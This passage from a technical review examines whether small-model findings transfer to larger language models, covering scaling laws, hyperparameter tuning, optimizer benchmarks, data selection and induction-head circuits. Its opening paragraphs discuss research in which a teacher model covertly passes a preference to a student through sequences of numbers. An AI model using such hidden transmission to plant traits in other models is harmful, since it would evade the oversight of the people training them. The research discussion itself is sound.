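The counts in every row were far above chance, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it makes a large difference in Pythia. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come from long fine-tuning that made the students worse at ordinary text, so these results may overstate what happens in practice.

A second mechanism probably contributes to these results. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Students of the same model still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. If different models associate some of the same numbers with the same animals, frequencies alone could carry a preference from one model to another. That transfer would depend on a statistic of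 the data, and the theorem would not apply to it. Tang and colleagues leave open what the shared mechanism is, if there is one.

The effect also depends on how long the models have trained. Tang and colleagues took copies of the 160-million-parameter models from different points in pretraining and used each copy as both teacher and student, so the two always had identical starting weights, as the theorem requires. Transmission through numbers was weak in the earlier copies and rose sharply late in pretraining, although the early teachers had already acquired the preference almost perfectly. The researchers also paired copies from different points and found that the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately. A team that tested only an early copy could easily miss an effect that is strong in the finished model, even though both have the same number of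 parameters.

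## Results that depend on how each model was tuned

Researchers often try to compare two training methods fairly by giving both the same hyperparameters. This can favor one method, because a learning rate that works well for it may work badly for the other. The mismatch can also grow or shrink with model size, and the comparison then shows a trend across sizes that has nothing to do with how either method works.

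Near the best learning rate, the loss rises roughly as a parabola:

L(x) = L\* + c · (x − x\*)²

Here x is the learning rate on a scale where adding 1 means doubling it, x\* is the best setting, L\* is the loss there, and c is the sensitivity to a wrong setting. If a baseline A and a new method B both train at the same x, B's loss minus A's is

(L\*_B − L\*_A) + c_B(x − x\*_B)² − c_A(x − x\*_A)²

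An explanation of why B is better applies only to the first bracket. The other two terms are the penalties for mistuning, and both c and x\* can change with model size.

Suppose that B's loss is 0.02 lower than A's at every size when both are well tuned, and that c is 0.01 for both methods. In a small model, the same learning rate is best for both, so a team that uses it measures the full 0.02 gain. In a larger model, the best learning rate falls to half that value for A and a quarter for B. If the team keeps the old value, A's loss rises by 0.01 and B's by 0.04, so B looks worse by 0.01. A change in sensitivity can also make the comparison misleading, even if the best settings never move. Suppose B's best learning rate is always four times A's, and the team always uses A's. This adds 0.04 to B's loss in a small model but only 0.01 in a large one where c has fallen to 0.0025, so B seems to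 harm small models and help large ones.

Small differences in loss matter because loss falls very slowly with compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exponent relating loss to compute is as low as 0.05 by some estimates. At that value, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent change in compute.

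Poor tuning can make two premises of the argument for transfer false. Premise 1 is false if the small model's result came from a badly chosen setting. Premise 4 is false if the result is real but a tuning mismatch that grows with scale cancels it at the target scale. In that case, better tuning would restore the result.

### The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann

Tuning also helps explain why parameters grow much faster than training tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, but not in Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 law. Lourie and colleagues note that the earlier law led developers to under-train their early language models. They report that Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to several choices of method, which affect small models most. These include how researchers counted parameters, how long they warmed up the learning rate, and whether they tuned hyperparameters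 separately at each scale.

The effect of how parameters are counted is the simplest to check. The smallest model in Lourie and colleagues' own series has a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 50,536 tokens, so the table that converts its final vectors into token scores has 3.2 million weights, or 93 per cent of the 3.5 million parameters they count. In their largest model, which has 270 million parameters, the same table makes up 19 per cent. Leaving the table out would reduce the smallest model's count proportionally far more than the largest's, which would alter the slope of any trend against parameter count.

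A less obvious problem is that using the same warmup length for every run can make the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it really does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every run spends its first 1.5 billion tokens raising the learning rate. With a budget of 10^18 operations, a compute-optimal model has about 91 million parameters and trains on 1.8 billion tokens, so warmup takes up 82 per cent of the run. A model twice as large would train on only 0.9 billion tokens and never finish warming up, so the experiment favours smaller models at this budget. At 10^22 operations, the compute-optimal run has 183 billion tokens, warmup is less than 1 per cent of it, and the bias disappears. Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of how fast the best model size grows was also higher than Hoffmann and colleagues'.

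### Why small models need more tuning

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a scaling law requires. For models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they drew more than 800 random combinations of hyperparameters at each size, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warmup and three other settings. They then checked what smaller samples would have shown. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. How they counted parameters mattered much less, since all six definitions they tried gave a reasonable law, though the six might not all recommend the same split between parameters and tokens.

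So many trials are needed because good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. With four random trials, the chance that at least one lands in this range is about 28 per cent for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger. If a researcher gives each size four trials, the smaller models will usually end up further from their best achievable loss, and the measured benefit of size will include the larger models' advantage in tuning.

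Lourie and colleagues also estimated an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which a wrong setting raises the loss. After M random trials, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Quadrupling the trials halves this distance if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. They found that γ fell towards 1 as models grew, while more training data had much less effect on it. The share of good settings depended on both model size and training data, and increasing either had little effect while the other was small.

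Models this small take little enough compute that their settings can be searched thoroughly. At a fixed ratio of data to parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But Lourie and colleagues point out that another parametrization, such as muP, might change how γ depends on size. They measured one family of models over one range of settings, and they don't give a number of trials that would be enough elsewhere.

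### Where to place normalisation layers

Lourie and colleagues tested where to place normalisation layers, a question that had taken the field about three years to settle. The original 2017 transformer normalised after adding each block's output to its input (post-norm), which made training delicate. A year later, other researchers moved the normalisation layers before the block's main computation (pre-norm). A 2019 comparison favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. Xiong and colleagues settled the question in 2020 by showing theoretically that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training.

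The new test used models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings at each size for pre-norm. For post-norm, which is harder to tune, they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. Pre-norm scaled better over this range. The comparison used about as much compute as a handful of training runs of a billion-parameter model.

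Which design is predicted to do better beyond the tested sizes depends on how the researchers fitted L0, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. When they let each design have its own L0, the fitted curves eventually crossed and post-norm did better, but when they required both designs to share one L0, pre-norm stayed ahead. The two versions predicted the results of the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the data don't show which is correct. Estimates of L0 also varied widely when the researchers repeated the fit on different samples of runs.

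They prefer pre-norm because it did better where the fits are most reliable, and because an architecture that nobody can tune is a poor choice even if its best possible loss is lower. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a design, but for a claim about much larger models, Xiong and colleagues' analysis of the gradients adds support that the fitted curves can't.

### Do faster optimizers lose their advantage?

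Whereas AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo multiply the gradient of a whole weight matrix by other matrices. In a simplified form of Muon, if the gradient matrix is U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of its independent directions, the update is proportional to

U Vᵀ

so every direction gets an equally strong step, including those in which the gradient is weak. Nothing in this description refers to model size. Published speedups over AdamW range from 1.4 to 2 times or more, mostly in small models.

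In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in September 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten such alternatives with far more careful tuning. Their models had 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. They measured speedup by how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. A speedup of 1.4 means AdamW needs 28 billion tokens to match the loss the other optimizer reaches with 20 billion.

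Part of the earlier gains came from weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Matrix-based optimizers were consistently the best in small models, but their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4x in the smallest models to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters.

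By contrast, at a given model size, the speedups of Muon, SOAP and Kron (another matrix-based method) increased as the models trained on more text. Muon performed best with up to four times the compute-optimal amount of text, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times.

A benchmark over a narrower range would have missed the decline. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found almost identical rankings at 124 and 210 million parameters. If the speedup falls evenly with each doubling of model size, Wen and colleagues' figures imply a drop of only about 0.07 between those two sizes, too little to reorder most optimizers. Semenov and colleagues also trained models with 720 million parameters, and there the order changed. Two optimizers that build on AdamW's update, AdEMAMix and MARS, led clearly, and AdamW overtook SOAP in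 the longest runs. But these runs used batches of about a million tokens instead of 131,000 and had fewer steps, so model size may not be the cause. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains much of the disagreement between the two benchmarks, because averaging gradients, as MARS and AdEMAMix do, helps most when batches are small and noisy.

### The reply about weight decay

A weak point in Wen and colleagues' result at 1.2 billion parameters is that they lacked the compute to tune every optimizer at that size, so they extrapolated from formulas fitted to the best settings in smaller models. They checked the formulas with a full search only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the formulas worked less well for Muon, its advantage would appear to shrink.

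Qiu and colleagues tested this possibility with models of the same widths and depths. (They report 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, probably because they include the embedding tables.) They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then set the learning rate for the larger models by muP's rule for that optimizer and made weight decay proportional to 1/width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 at every size. When they instead left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged, the speedup vanished quickly as the models grew.

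Another of their tests suggests that applying the same tuning rule to two optimizers can make a comparison unfair. Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of ηλ, the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, falls roughly as 1/width for every optimizer they tested. (Kosson and colleagues found good transfer with a constant ηλ, but they trained every width on the same amount of text, whereas Qiu and colleagues used more text for larger models.) AdamW's η already falls as 1/width, so its λ can stay constant, but Muon's best η for hidden layers stays about the same as they widen, so its λ has to fall. A researcher who keeps λ constant for both optimizers therefore tunes AdamW correctly but gives Muon too much weight decay, by a factor that grows with model size. Scaling both of Muon's settings as 1/width, which works for AdamW, also failed, cutting Muon's speedup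 to below 1.1 in the largest model.

Wen and colleagues treated only the learning rate as needing adjustment when they scaled Muon up, so constant weight decay may explain some of the decline they found. Their largest model was three times as wide as their smallest, which would call for shrinking the weights a third as much per step. But their searches gave them reason to keep weight decay constant. On models of up to about 520 million parameters, a single value for Muon always came within 0.0064 of the best loss. With an exponent of 0.05 and a loss of about 3, that gap is equivalent to roughly 4 per cent of compute. Constant weight decay therefore can't account for much of the decline at those sizes, though it could matter more at 1.2 billion parameters, where they never searched Muon's settings.

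The two studies also differ in batch size, which was at least 0.4 million tokens for Wen and colleagues and about 0.12 million for Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues expect larger batches to help the matrix-based optimizers, so batch size doesn't explain their larger gain. The amount of training text may matter more. Wen and colleagues measured their speedup of 1.1 in runs that used up to eight times the compute-optimal amount, whereas Qiu and colleagues developed their weight decay rule for compute-optimal training. Qiu and colleagues also found that the compute-optimal ratio depends on the optimizer, at 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon on their dataset, so even training both optimizers at the same ratio can favour one of them.

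Qiu and colleagues show that the advantage need not shrink up to 1.4 billion parameters, and that a wrong scaling rule is enough to make it shrink. They checked their rule by halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models, which never improved the result, so their evidence on properly tuned Muon is stronger than Wen and colleagues' at the largest size. Searching Muon's learning rate and weight decay separately in Wen and colleagues' own setup at 1.2 billion parameters would be even more convincing.

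Neither study supports an estimate of Muon's speedup over AdamW for frontier models. The developers of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, trained it with a variant of Muon. This shows that the method can work at that scale, but one run doesn't measure its speedup. Ranganath (2026) still warns in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, that reported gains may shrink in fairer or larger tests.

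### Choosing training data with small models

Companies also use small models to choose training data. One team trains a small model on each candidate dataset, always with the same hyperparameters, and recommends the dataset that gives the best result. Another team then trains the large model and tunes its hyperparameters for that dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that the company wants the dataset that is best after tuning, but the small models only show which is best at one particular setting.

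Even at a single model size, the learning rate can change which dataset looks better. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters separately on DCLM, a public web dataset, and on a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. At one common learning rate, the original gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores, but at a slightly higher rate, the version with less repetition did better on both. They found that dataset rankings were much less sensitive to batch size, weight decay and the data ratio.

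A single step of gradient descent shows how this can happen. If g is the gradient on the training data and v the gradient on the validation data, a step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

−η · (v·g) + ½η² · gᵀHg

where H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term rewards training data that push the model in the direction the validation data require. The second penalises steps that are too long for the curvature. Suppose v·g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 400 for A and 200 for B. For any learning rate below 0.001, A lowers the loss more, and above 0.001 B does.

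Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, about 10^−5 to 10^−6, so that the first term dominates. They also prove that, for a simplified model that learns only a weighting of fixed random features, two datasets will with high probability rank in the same order as they would at infinite width if the model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough.

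To test the remedy, they built 23 datasets that differed in their sources, quality filters and removal of duplicates. In more than 20,000 training runs, they trained small models of three families on each dataset, along with larger models of up to a billion parameters whose hyperparameters they tuned separately for each dataset. When the small models used ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between their ordering of the datasets and the large model's was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With very low learning rates, it was above 0.92 for all three families. The improvement held on nearly all the individual text domains and benchmarks. Choosing from the few datasets that small models ranked highest at the usual learning rate could result in a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset.

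Tuning the larger models separately makes this good evidence, because it tests the small runs against the decision a company has to make. But the largest models were only about eight times the size of the 125-million-parameter ones. Ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures drawn from the Pile, which also supplied the validation text. Training at a very low learning rate mainly measures how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so this choice of data may suit the method unusually well.

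Lourie and colleagues are more cautious about using small models to study data. They judge a change by its effect on pretraining loss, which is reasonable as long as the training text stays the same, because models with equal loss then have similar abilities even when their sizes or architectures differ. This may not hold when the training text changes. A model trained mostly on computer code and one trained mostly on news might reach the same loss but be good at quite different things. Predicting abilities directly is also difficult, since earlier work by some of the same researchers found that as few as 39 per cent of benchmark tasks scaled reliably. Lourie and colleagues conclude that their method suits changes to the model and that research on data probably needs other techniques.

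Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by checking rankings on five benchmarks as well as on loss. But their remedy can't reveal what a small model is unable to learn. If the model is too small to store rare facts, a dataset whose main advantage is that it contains them may look no better than other datasets, whatever the learning rate.

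## Circuits that recur across model sizes

Two models can compute an answer in the same way even when differences in tuning give them different losses. Researchers can therefore also compare small and large models by checking whether the same circuits form in both. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads in different layers.

### How the induction circuit works

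An attention head scores each position by multiplying two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the position it is scoring, and dividing by a constant. It turns the scores s into weights that add up to 1, so position j gets the weight

α(j) = e^(s(j)) / Σ_k e^(s(k))

The head also computes a value from each position's vector. It averages the values using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the vector at the current position, where later layers can use it.

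Suppose a model has to continue the text "The cat sat. The cat" (ignoring the full stop). In an early layer, a previous-token head, which attends to the position before the current one, copies the first "cat" into the vector at "sat". In a later layer, the induction head at the final "cat" produces a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by "cat". The head therefore copies "sat", making "sat" more likely as the next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this link K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's keys.

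If "sat" has a score of 6 and the other four positions have 0, "sat" gets 99 per cent of the attention weight. With 999 other positions at 0, the same score would give it only 29 per cent. The calculation depends on the length of the context but not on the parameter count.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). Because the tokens are random, a memorised phrase can't produce the result. They report that induction heads form early in training in language models of every size, provided the models have more than one layer. Their evidence on how much of in-context learning these heads account for is weaker for large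 models.

### Why training produces the circuit

If a news report mentions a witness named Edith Quill, "Quill" will probably follow the next "Edith" too. No model can learn this from other text, however many parameters it has. Suppose "Quill" follows half the time, and a model without the circuit gives it a probability of 0.01. Raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the average loss at such positions by about 1.6, so gradient descent favours the circuit in any model that can form it.

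Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested which statistics of the text matter. They trained 60 two-layer models, each with 50 million parameters, on artificial text that varied in frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, counting only cases where a different token followed the first occurrence. Reliability is how often that following token also comes after the repeat.

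At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 0.3, but they never formed at a reliability of 0.1. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, yet only the second combination produced induction heads. Forming them therefore requires reliable repetitions, and a large total number is not enough.

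Like other data statistics, repetition statistics don't depend on parameter count, but they do change with context length, since longer stretches of text contain more repetitions. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed.

They also found that two training settings predict when the heads begin to form. With B as the number of sequences in a batch and C as the number of tokens in each, the number of training tokens at that point is about

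N = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Here N is the number of tokens, not parameters. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts about 46 million training tokens. For the Pythia models, which used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 820 million. Including parameter count did not significantly improve the prediction for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. A token count from one small model can therefore be badly wrong for a large model trained with different settings, even if model size doesn't affect the count.

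### What makes two circuits the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five criteria for comparing circuits in different models: function, timing in training, position, relation to other components, and arrangement in weight space. Trott treats only a shared function as necessary; the other criteria describe how far the similarity extends. Trott argues that induction heads meet the first four.

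The evidence that circuits recur across model sizes is strongest for their function, because attention heads that match and copy appear in models of many sizes. The evidence on when circuits form is good for models trained with the same settings. If the settings differ, two models can form the same circuit after very different numbers of training tokens, so a difference in timing is weak evidence that their circuits differ.

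The positions of heads need a looser standard of comparison, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer and models differ in depth. Researchers usually compare relative depth. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found induction heads mostly in early-middle layers. But *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model that compresses its keys and values into one shared representation, and found all five of its induction heads in layer 12. Its previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, so they still came before the induction heads, as usual. The paper suggests that the compression makes it efficient for induction heads to share a layer, though one model is not enough to confirm this.

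Induction heads automatically meet the relational criterion if their definition includes the previous-token head. But Olsson and colleagues define them only by their behaviour, which a model could in principle produce in another way. For example, an early head could find the first "cat" and record its position, and a later head could attend one place further on. Researchers who find matching and copying in a large model therefore have to check which earlier heads this behaviour depends on.

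A related circuit has a similar structure in two larger models, Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (7 billion). *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied sums whose answers are all one too high and found previous-token heads together with what it calls function induction heads in both models, with mostly consistent results.

Trott offers no evidence that induction heads have a common arrangement in weight space. Models of different widths have weight matrices of different shapes, so researchers can't compare them entry by entry. They could compare summary properties such as eigenvalues, but Olsson and colleagues, who used eigenvalues to detect induction heads in small models, found this kind of analysis much more complicated in large ones.

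To apply an explanation of a model's behaviour to a larger model, researchers need the circuit's function and relations to match. To disable the circuit in the larger model, they also need to know its position, which they will usually have to search for again.

### Attention to the previous token

Trott tested two of the criteria, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The experiment used nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The versions started from different random seeds. Trott gave each model sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and measured the average weight that each head put on the preceding token:

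R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the weight from token i to the token before it, and the sum leaves out the first token because it has no token before it.

The strongest such head in each model developed in almost the same way. Its attention to the previous token began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and positions agreed little between models of different sizes.

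In larger models, attention to the previous token began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The component appears in all four sizes, but researchers can't use its strength in a small model to estimate its strength in a larger one.

The timing is consistent partly because Pythia models of every size train on the same text with the same batch size. The saved copies are also sparse, with step counts that double up to 512 and then jump to 1,000, so many differences in onset would be too small to see in a single model. This may help explain why Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size on the onset of induction heads, whereas Trott, with 36 models, found a small effect for a different kind of head.

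Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model's predictions depend on them. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) warns in its title against inferring such dependence from attention patterns. A head may attend to the previous token without passing on anything that later layers use.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), tested causal role directly. One of its four tasks was indirect object identification, in which a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary", using the scores the model produces before it converts them to probabilities. A difference of 2 means that "Mary" is e², or about 7.4, times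 as probable as "John".

To find the circuit, they also used a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the signals along some connections with those from the corrupted one. If the model still gave "Mary" a higher probability than the other name, it didn't need the original signals on those connections. They looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced the signals on all the others.

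The resulting algorithm has three steps. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct later attention away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout 300 billion tokens of training. The heads that carried out a given step often changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and overall performance barely changed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports similar compensation among induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model, where some strengthened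 as others weakened, but not in the 14-million-parameter model.

To see whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues disabled each of its steps and measured the damage as a share of that caused by disabling every component that could have affected the same stage. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that premise 3 held over that range. The match was incomplete because the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads.

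Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task, although the lower values are weak evidence with so few model sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the share of a model's connections that are in the circuit falls with size, from about 30 per cent in Pythia-70M to about 3 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. The two findings are compatible because the larger model has eight times as many attention heads, and so roughly 64 times as many possible connections. Its circuit therefore has about six times as many connections, even though the share is a tenth as large.

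Tigges and colleagues measured only the behaviour of the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because finding their circuits would have taken too much compute. These models learned the name task more slowly than the mid-sized ones. The researchers also caution that they studied one model family and tasks simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

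Even for this task, the smallest usable model depends on the test. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that GPT-2 small, in which other researchers first described the circuit, ranked the right name first in only 13 per cent of the paper's examples and above the wrong name in 57 per cent. Of the models it compared that were trained on natural text, the smallest to solve the task reliably had about a billion parameters.

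### Larger models and a different kind of attention

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The standard techniques for finding circuits still worked, but the researchers could only partly explain what the components represented. This is encouraging for the methods, but it doesn't show that any particular small-model circuit is present at that size.

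Venkatesh's own experiments use models of up to 7 billion parameters and compare Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of attention heads share keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, the most damaging first, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent. The table shows how many heads this took.

| Model | Induction on random tokens | Choosing the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | no working circuit found | 5 |
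| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that how widely a circuit spreads depends more on the type of attention than on parameter count, but acknowledges that the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The counts may not be comparable either. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven attention heads share each set of keys and values. If every removal disables a shared set, six removals affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

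In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head was in the first layer for both the name task and factual recall. Removing it may damage early processing that many tasks need, rather than a circuit specific to either task. The results show that the number of important heads in a model from one family can poorly predict the number in a similarly sized model from another.

### Different algorithms for the same task

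Models can also solve the same task equally well with different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Many of the networks represented numbers as points on a circle. To add two numbers, some of these networks added the angles of their points (the Clock algorithm), while others took the midpoint between the points and worked out the answer from its direction (the Pizza algorithm).

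If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the scores for a possible answer c to a + b are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the Pizza score is also multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. On a 12-hour clock, this factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3. It is zero for 1 and 7 because they lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers arranged differently.

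A network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm, and one that gave both numbers constant attention used Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. The switch also depended on width, so this example doesn't rule out an effect of size. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks share a single abstract algorithm. So whether two networks share an algorithm can depend on how abstractly researchers describe it. Predicting that sums of opposite numbers will be hard requires the more detailed description.

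Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that model size had little effect on which of two algorithms a language model learned for one task. They trained models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and report the order after each one. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combined the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 100. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then determined which of the remaining orders was correct. The researchers identified the algorithms by replacing internal activations and testing what information each layer contained. They regard the results as consistent with the algorithms rather than proof of every detail.

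Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned, but architecture and initial weights had the largest effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to combine rearrangements directly, while those trained from scratch tended to start with the odd-or-even shortcut. Training pretrained Pythia models first to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd or even made them consistently learn the shortcut.

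Models that used the shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences, so the choice of algorithm affects behaviour. Suppose a team trains a small Pythia model from scratch, finds the shortcut, and predicts the same weakness in a large pretrained model. The prediction may well be wrong, even though model size hardly affects the choice of algorithm, because the large model was not trained under the condition that favoured the shortcut. Premise 3 would then be false for a reason unrelated to size. The team could find this out with little compute by repeating the experiment with a pretrained small model and several data orders, and reporting how often each algorithm appears.

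## When a circuit persists but explains less of the behaviour

A large model can contain the same circuit as a small one but rely on it much less, because other components also produce the behaviour. Premise 3 would then be true and premise 4 false. In-context learning is a good test of this because induction heads are a leading explanation for it, and researchers have removed them from models of many sizes.

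### How Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues distinguished the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning from the claim that the heads account for most of it. They graded their evidence separately for large models, small models, and small attention-only models, which lack the networks that process each position independently.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with both parts | Large |
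|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablation. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not ablate their full-scale models, where they relied mainly on timing. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. This drop grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed. Its final value was about the same in models of very different sizes, provided they had more than one layer.

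"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" altered the architecture so that each attention head could mix information about the previous token into its keys. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, then learned in context. This is good evidence that induction is enough to greatly improve in-context learning, but it doesn't show what other mechanisms a large model might use.

For large models, Olsson and colleagues argued partly from continuity, reasoning that if the mechanism changed with size, some measurement should show it, and none did. Their own caveats suggest a possible reason the measurements could miss such a change. Predictions at the 50th token improve during training, so keeping the same gap between them and predictions at the 500th may require additional mechanisms. They also noted that larger models have more heads, so other combinations of heads might account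 for more of the ability than induction heads do.

### Heads that represent the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) identified another kind of head. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "hot: cold" and "big: small" and ends with "early:". The right answer, "late", isn't in the prompt, so a head that only copies earlier tokens can't supply it. The model has to infer that the task is to give opposites.

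To find the heads that carry this information, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that it no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer y:

S = P(y | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

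If the replacement raises the probability of "late" from 0.05 to 0.12, the head's score for that prompt is 0.07. Heads with high average scores are called function-vector heads, and a task's function vector is the sum of their average outputs on that task.

Adding this vector can make a model perform the task without any examples. It raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures include only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

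### Removing each kind of head

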